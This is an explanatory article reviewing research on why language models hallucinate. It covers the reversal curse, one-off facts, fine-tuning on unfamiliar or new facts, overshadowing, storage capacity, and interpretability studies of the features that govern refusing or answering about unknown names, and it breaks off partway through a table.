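A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. They then asked about the facts in both orders:

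| Order in training | Accuracy when the question used the same order | Accuracy when the question reversed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. When a question reversed the training order, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same data.

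The training loss helps explain this. For the sentence about Hawthorne, the loss includes the probability of "Abyssal Melodies" given "Uriah Hawthorne", but not the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" given "Abyssal Melodies". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" pushes the probability of B given A towards 1, while the probability of A given B never rises above chance. So left-to-right prediction matters here, although it doesn't affect the bound for one-off facts.

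Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When they asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it succeeded 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 parent–child pairs and asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 succeeded only 33% of the time, even though it had ten attempts per question and needed only one correct answer. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

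This evidence is weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiment because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem is in retrieving stored facts rather than in logic.

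In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved performance on reversed questions. However, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training fixes of this general kind seem to make a model store the two directions as separate entries, as if they were two facts.

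The effect is much smaller in current models. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the models had linked the two items but couldn't always produce the answer without seeing it. Berglund and colleagues found no such link for their made-up celebrities. The results may differ because the web states many Wikipedia facts in both orders.

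### Changing the share of one-off facts

All these experiments measure accuracy, but a model can have low accuracy without hallucinating if it abstains. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) measured false statements directly and tested the one-off-fact bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data.

The researchers began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example listed six items about a real film: an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. The researchers drew 10,000 examples from a pool with many copies of some facts and few of others, and changed the distribution of copies to vary the share of facts that appeared only once. Each model then generated 10,000 lists. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists rose roughly in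 a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but the theorem only sets a minimum for the share of output that is false, roughly the one-off share minus miscalibration. If every fact is a one-off and only half the output is false, the bound holds only if miscalibration is around 50%. Miscalibration rose with the share of one-off facts. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the type and size of the model, so they used the bound as a guide and didn't test it strictly.

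The experiment also can't separate the effect of one-off facts from the effect of the number of different facts. A sample of 10,000 examples with fewer one-off facts contains fewer different facts, so the model has fewer to memorize and fewer to mix up.

The theorem also implies that a less calibrated model may hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns kept the share of one-off facts fixed and counted some of the training examples twice. In some cases, double-counting about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false lists, while miscalibration rose.

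They then fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on synthetic biographies. Fewer one-off facts again meant fewer false statements. In the smallest T5 model, with 28% one-off facts, giving 5% of the examples ten times their usual weight near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

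However, the same change at the end of training made GPT-2 hallucinate more. GPT-2 hallucinated less only when the extra weight came at the start, and then only by 8–10%. T5 didn't improve with the extra weight at the start, and neither family improved with it at both ends. The theorem doesn't predict that timing matters, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. GPT-2 predicts text strictly from left to right, as most chatbots do, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how a chatbot would behave.

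These experiments support the claim that one-off facts and hallucination rise together. They don't give a hallucination rate for a frontier model, whose training data mix rare facts with common ones, arguments, fiction and mistakes. The training examples in the experiments also contained only facts, so the models had no examples of answering "I don't know".

### Why a model invents an answer

A model learns the form of an answer much more easily than its content. Many texts show that a date comes after "was born on", that visa rules specify a number of days, and that a treaty has a partner and a year. A model can apply these patterns to a person or country that never appeared in its training data. But it can learn a particular person's birthday only from texts about that person. GPT-4o's answer about Hackergame fits this explanation, since the model had learned what challenge names look like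 but not the real names.

Fine-tuning can then make the model give a specific answer even when it has no information to base it on. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain questions about strangers' birthdays, and every answer is a date. If the model can't connect the people to their dates, it minimizes its loss by giving each of 365 dates the same probability, for an average loss of 5.90. If it reserved 20% of its probability for "I don't know", the loss would rise to 6.12. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I don't know" towards zero. Sampling then produces one specific date, as it did for Kalai's birthday.

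Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, developed this idea into a general hypothesis. They call a fine-tuning example unfamiliar if it involves concepts beyond the base model's knowledge. The model struggles to learn the right answer to each of these examples, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

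P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the target answer or the reward function for example i, and L is the loss. P is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that a model's answers get closer to P_unf as questions become less familiar.

### Relabelling the unfamiliar examples

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used the base model to measure how unfamiliar each question was. For TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question and counted how many were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used the probability the base model gave the correct option.

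Researchers fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over options A to D. The second model's data differed only in the unfamiliar questions, where half of the correct answers were B and half were C. Both models tended to choose the right option on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

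On TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the fine-tuning data:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often it output "I don't know" |

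The random labels are a control. The last two models were trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only the one trained with those answers on unfamiliar questions learned when to abstain.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a correct answer earned a reward of +2 and a wrong one earned −3. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options earns an average of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model in the first version guessed more, and the model in the second abstained more.

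These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can determine what a small model does when it lacks an answer. But each model learned only one task. Developers train a chatbot on many tasks, so it may not have a single default answer for every unfamiliar question. Developers would also have to redo the labels for each model, because a question that is unfamiliar to a model with 7 billion parameters may be easy for a larger one.

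Kang and colleagues also say that their hypothesis describes entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real ones are partly familiar. The question about a visa for Wakanda is partly familiar, because the training data contain plenty of text about Wakanda and about visas, but probably very little about visas for Wakanda. The hypothesis doesn't settle whether the model would correct the premise or make up a visa rule in the usual form.

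### Long answers

If a model could write half of a long answer correctly, such as a biography, training it to say "I don't know" would also remove the correct half. The ideal training answer would leave out only the unfamiliar details, but writing such answers takes a lot of work. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scores the answers.

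Reward models can hallucinate too. When all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were correct answers, it gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true. When those examples were all false, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores. Kang and colleagues expected overly high scores to do more harm, because they would teach the main model to make things up more often.

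To avoid this, they built what they call a conservative reward model. They used Llama 2 7B both to write the training answers and as the starting point for the reward model. The two models therefore lacked the same knowledge, so details the reward model could not verify were mostly false and got low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which contained correct details that Llama 2 could not verify. An automatic fact checker supplied the training scores, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

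They then used both reward models to train Llama 2 to write biographies and to summarise the plots of books and films. The table gives the share of facts in the answers that were true:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Fine-tuning, then the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version scored higher because it stated far fewer false facts. It still stated about as many true facts as the standard version and at least as many as the model with fine-tuning only.

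One test question was about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show. The model that was only fine-tuned described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets. This is still slightly wrong, since it was a television series, but it leaves out the made-up dog and boy.

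## Whether overfitting and memorisation cause hallucination

People often blame hallucination on overfitting, but they may only mean that a model repeats a pattern from its training data in the wrong place. In the narrower machine learning sense, a model is overfitting when further training lowers its loss on the training text but raises its loss on held-out text, which developers set aside and never train on.

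The following example uses invented numbers for a model that trains on the same small collection of texts several times. Developers call each pass an epoch.

| Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 1.80 |

Between the first and third epochs the gap grows, but the model still gets better at predicting new text, so the extra training is worthwhile. By the tenth epoch it has overfitted. The probability it typically gives to the actual next token has dropped from 14% to 9% on new text and risen to 55% on the training text.

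An overfitted model doesn't have to produce falsehoods. The program that only recites documents from an error-free collection is as overfitted as possible. It gives every new text a probability of zero, so its held-out loss is infinite, but nothing it outputs is false. In the earlier birthday example, the calibrated model predicted new text better than the cautious one but made five times as many errors.

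Memorisation is also separate from hallucination. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more training text word for word when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data, and when the prompt quotes more of it. This is a privacy problem, but copying a true sentence doesn't make it false, and models need memorisation to answer questions about birthdays correctly.

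Overfitting requires repetition, and pretraining may involve little of it. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers almost always train large models for a single epoch on trillions of tokens. In a single pass, the loss on each text is measured before the model learns from that text, so the training loss is in effect a held-out loss. Popular passages still recur because many websites copy them. Practice may have changed since 2024, and companies disclose little about how often they repeat data when training their current models. But if a base model was trained on most of its data only once, overfitting is a poor explanation for most of its errors. Overfitting is more likely in fine-tuning, where developers often go through a small set of examples several times.

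### Fine-tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it get old ones wrong. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which facts the model had already learned, they asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers in the prompt. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

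| Category | The base model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
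| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions from different categories. They stopped training either when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

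| Fine-tuning questions | Accuracy on all test questions: stopped early / 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known test questions: stopped early / 50 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | 40.5% / 40.0% | 98.7% / 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% / 43.2% | 98.4% / 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% / 35.4% | 95.0% / 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% / 25.8% | 95.6% / 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had answered such questions correctly every time. This is overfitting in the strict sense, since accuracy on the training questions rose to 100% while accuracy on new questions fell. Repetition alone didn't cause the drop, because 50 epochs on highly known facts did almost no harm. The damage depends on the model learning facts that are new to it.

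Stopping early helps because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the point where held-out accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples in a mixed set but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the results from all their mixed sets:

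accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

Each unknown fine-tuning example the model learned did about as much harm as a known one did good. The effect was smaller but still present on types of question that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so learning where an unfamiliar town is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

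The researchers then took a training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model and relabelled those examples as "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was wrong on about 22% of all the questions, compared with 57% for the model trained on the original labels. It also gave fewer correct answers, 36% instead of 43%. After 50 epochs, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%, so the relabelling removed most of the harm from long training.

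The study used one model and short questions, and it counted any drop in accuracy as hallucination. That is reasonable when the model answers every question, but the study provides little evidence about long answers, which may mix known and unknown facts.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis in what it has stored. Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiments point to a similar habit on unfamiliar questions. But here the model gets familiar questions wrong, and in a follow-up, a team that includes Gekhman favours a different explanation for those errors.

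In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models (Qwen 2.5 in two sizes, and Llama 3.1 8B). After fine-tuning on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy on held-out known facts fell about 15 percentage points from its peak of 93%. They then compared three possible causes: a copied habit of answering, a lack of room for more facts, and interference between facts that the model represents in similar ways.

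To separate these, they taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, but the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

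Limited storage capacity can't easily explain this result, because the model had to store the same number of facts in both cases. The model also wasn't close to full. Identifying one of about 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so a million such facts take about 7.6 million bits, a tiny part of what a model with 1.5 billion parameters can probably store. A general habit of guessing is also a poor explanation, since the number of unknown facts was the same. Guessing could still play a part if the model does it only for names that look like real places.

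Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model as an associative memory. The model represents each place as a list of numbers, called its key, and pairs the key with an answer. A training step on a new fact j changes the score of answer y for an old fact h by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_j − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the size of the training step. The middle factor measures how much the step pushes towards answer y, where u_y and u_j represent answer y and the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If Bergadena's key is similar to Milan's, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A random identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so teaching the model the same fact about that identifier changes its answer for Milan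 less.

The formula greatly simplifies a real network, but its main prediction held up. The researchers made two more sets of names by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters. On a scale where 1 means identical, the four kinds of name had average similarities to real cities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71 before fine-tuning. After the model learned 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy on real places fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 percentage points respectively.

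The hallucination caused by long training on new facts can also be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts and, in further training, penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 percentage points instead of 15.

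### False confidence about strangers

The fine-tuning experiments don't show when a model first becomes confident about things it hasn't learned. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this during pretraining in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence. They never repeated a biography exactly, and they tested the models on new wordings, so a model could do well only by learning facts about a person, not by memorising sentences.

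The models first learned how common each answer was in the whole population. They stayed at that level for a time that grew roughly in proportion to the number of people. Then they started to learn facts about individuals. At about the same time, they became overconfident about people who weren't in the training data.

The researchers could detect this from the loss. A model that has learned nothing about a person does best by using the population's distribution. For birthdays, that is an even spread over 365 dates, which gives a loss of 5.90. If the model instead puts half its probability on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss on strangers rises to 6.57, because the favoured date is nearly always wrong. Zucchet and colleagues found a rise of this kind. The models were less confident about strangers than about people in the training data, but still more confident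 than was justified.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what counts as a new example. The models kept improving on new sentences about familiar people, so by that measure they weren't overfitting. But they got worse on sentences about new people while improving on the training population, which fits the definition of overfitting. A developer whose held-out text is mostly about familiar people would see the loss fall and might miss the problem. The problem also arose without repeated sentences, so it can occur even in a single pass over the data.

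Fine-tuning these models on new people damaged what they had stored about the original ones. Most of the loss came within the first few hundred training steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. In Gekhman's experiment the harm came later, as the model learned the unknown facts. This may be because Zucchet's models were tiny and contained little except biographies. In both studies, however, training on familiar facts was safe. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its pretraining data, accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70% without the sudden collapse.

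### When a common pattern wins

Some writers use "overfitting" for errors in which a model gives the usual answer to an unusual question. For example, one model named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this overshadowing. The model associates "North Korea" with Kim so strongly that the word "singer" has too little effect on the answer.

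In a second paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the group trained models from scratch on artificial statements without any errors. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". One kind occurred between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The researchers measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave the common ending where that was correct. This relative error rate followed

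R = α log(P / P_c)

where P is how many times as common the dominant statement is, and α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Each doubling of P therefore added the same amount to the error rate. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the prompt compared with its distinctive part, and with the size of the model.

The effect of length matters for questions about fictional places. In "What visa does a British tourist need for Wakanda?", only one of the nine words separates the question from thousands of similar ones about real countries. If overshadowing works the same way in ordinary text as in the artificial data, the model should tend to answer as it would for a real country. The effect of model size is harder to accept as a general rule, because larger models recall more rare facts in other tests.

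Overshadowing is better described as overgeneralisation, the term Zhang and colleagues use, than as overfitting in the strict sense. In one respect it is the opposite of overfitting, because the rare statements were in the training data and a model that gives them the common ending has failed to fit them. Favouring the common pattern also usually helps a model predict new text, where the pattern is just as common.

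Memorised facts can also override the information in a prompt. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference if it also classed the conclusion as true when asked separately. The figures for LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were 1.9 and 2.0. The last two are base models, so the bias probably comes from pretraining. All three models were also more likely to wrongly accept an inference from a rarer phrase to a more common one.

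In these cases the stored statement may be true, but the model wrongly uses it to decide whether the conclusion follows, which is a different question. Memorisation contributes to the error, although the fault lies in how the model uses the memory.

Those models are old, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in much newer ones. The researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked separately about the decisive fact for each scientist, to see whether the model could recall it.

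| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices where the model answered both separate questions correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |
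| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |

Many of the errors therefore occurred even though the model could produce the relevant facts. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings made no errors at all. (Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading.)

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are more frequent in the training data. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models had the facts. Their theorem assumes that, once a question names two candidates, the rest of the prompt doesn't change how plausible each one is. This assumption almost guarantees that the more frequent association prevails, though they also derive a version that lets the prompt have a limited effect. They couldn't measure frequencies in the companies' training data, but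 they did measure how famous each scientist was, and all the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors depend instead on the association between a person and a particular award or field, but they haven't tested this directly.

### Training until the loss is near zero

Li, Consul and their co-authors, then at the AI company Lamini, argue that the usual training recipe causes hallucination because it fits facts too loosely. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on questions whose answers they had replaced with random strings of 32 characters. After about 100 epochs, the training loss was close to zero. When asked which tower of the Golden Gate Bridge a man named Dave Aguilar had climbed, and in what year, the model answered, as in its training data, that he had climbed the south tower in a year consisting of random letters and digits.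 Its answers to unrelated questions stayed mostly the same.

They conclude that models have plenty of room to store facts, and that ordinary measures of generalisation can't distinguish a model that recalls a fact exactly from one that gets it wrong. They report that two models, one with 0% accuracy on a test of exact recall and the other with 100%, scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This is a good argument against using held-out loss to judge factual accuracy. That loss is averaged over every token, including many word choices that don't affect accuracy, so a few wrong dates barely change it.

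Li and colleagues' broader claims are less convincing. They say their results rule out missing data as a sufficient explanation of hallucination, but they showed only that a model can memorise answers it sees 100 times. A model can't memorise an answer it has never seen, and training it on other answers doesn't teach it to abstain.

Li and colleagues' evidence that long training is harmless also appears to conflict with Gekhman's, where 50 epochs on unknown facts did great damage. Their evidence that other abilities survived is mainly a handful of sample answers. They also trained on a subset of a small test set, while Kaplan and colleagues used 8,000 unknown facts, and interference grows with the number of similar facts. Li and colleagues froze the original model and trained a small set of added parameters, but this probably isn't what protected it, since Kaplan and colleagues tried the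 same technique and still saw substantial forgetting.

Finally, the company had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The paper proposes a product, Lamini-1, that stores facts in a large collection of small add-on modules and trains only the relevant ones, partly to avoid training a whole model for 100 epochs. Li and colleagues estimated that training a model with 400 billion parameters for that long would take three months on 350,000 chips, and that the electricity alone would cost $68 million.

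### How many facts fit in a model

Li and colleagues also claim that a model can store any set of facts as soon as it has more parameters than facts. This can't be right for facts of every length. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models trained on artificial facts store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A random string of 32 capital letters and digits contains 165 bits, so storing it would take about 83 parameters.

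A birthday without the year is one of 365 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most about 235 million birthdays, and only if it stored nothing else. An earlier paper in the same series (2023) used full birth dates with 200 possible years, 12 months and 28 days. Each takes 16 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 125 million. The true limit would be lower, since the model also has to store the names that go with the dates.

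Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the first figure to about 420 million. They trained hundreds of small models on datasets of different sizes, including random data with no patterns to learn. With ordinary text, the models memorised examples until they reached capacity. As the data grew further, they memorised less about each example and relied more on general patterns.

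Capacity may not be the main limit on how well large models learn well-documented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 epochs. The number of epochs matters as much as the number of parameters, because a model may not retain a fact that appears only once in training, even if it could easily store it. For such facts, more repetition in pretraining should reduce errors, the opposite of what we would expect if overfitting caused them.

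Neither limit is likely to matter for a place as well documented as Wakanda. Whether the country is real or fictional is one bit of information, so a large model that treats Wakanda as real has very probably stored the fact that it is fictional but failed to use that fact.

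## What happens inside a model when it recognises a name

A model may fail to use a fact it has stored, and it may decline to answer or make something up when it has stored nothing about a place. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between its input and its output, have tried to find out what determines the outcome. Much of their work compares a model's internal state for names it can recall facts about with its state for names it can't. "Recognising" a name is shorthand for this difference.

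### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list contains 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They call a pattern that corresponds to a recognisable concept a feature.

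One tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list x from a large dictionary of patterns:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the pattern, or direction, of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the number of active features, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, so the name is an interpretation.

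A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a city exists, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations. In steering, they replace an activation vector x with x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to that direction.

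### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a 30-million-feature substitute for part of the model and traced how those features influenced each other on particular prompts. They then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

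The first test used a name Haiku had no information about, Michael Batkin. When given the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, without the usual chat format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the second case, features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Features that are active in almost any user conversation turn on this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default.

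For Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

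This explains how a model can invent facts about a name it recognises. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to turn off the default of declining, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

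Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### Features for known and unknown cities

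In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar features in three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 7,904 cities from Wikidata, along with thousands of basketball players, films and songs, and asked the models for facts such as a city's country or population. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

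They then scored every feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones, and vice versa. To find features that worked for more than one kind of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature was active on "San Francisco", and the top unknown-name feature was active on the city of "Anthon" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

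These features do not seem to just track how predictable the words are, even though famous names are easier to predict. Across a large sample of web text, their activity had almost no correlation (at most 0.07) with the probability the model gave to each token. They also responded as expected to the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active on 53% of these titles and the known-name feature on 6%.

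In the steering tests, the researchers asked the assistant versions of the models 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the Gemma 2 2B assistant decline nearly every time. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

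The strength of steering matters, as the answers to a question about the birthplace of a player named Leo Barnhorst show. The model had no correct information about him:

| Strength (α) of the unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B's answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 | It has no access to such information |
| 400 | It couldn't find any information about him |
| 500 | The question is about "a professional soccer player" |
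| 1,200 | A garbled word, then an apology |

At a strength of 500, the model was making things up again, since all the players in the researchers' dataset were basketball players. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 in their main test, which are about twice the overall size of the activations they modify.

Steering may work by changing how much weight the model gives to a name. To answer a question about a city, the model needs attention heads in its later layers to copy facts from the position of the city's name to the end of the prompt. In the experiments, these heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature lowered that weight even for known names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve what it had stored.

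The results carried over only partly to the other two models. Steering affected refusals less in both, and in Llama the known-name feature didn't reduce them at all. In Gemma 2 9B, only one of ten comparisons found that the top unknown-name feature lowered attention significantly more than a random feature did.

### Does the model use these features?

Such large changes may trigger processes that the feature never triggers in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the two features from Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed that the original steering worked, and then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name, to a value that sometimes occurs naturally or to the much higher one that steering produces. Each test used 400 questions about unknown names:

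| Change to the unknown-name feature | Change in abstention, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Original steering, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 (from 33% to 79%) |
| Same high value, last token of the name only | +12.0 |
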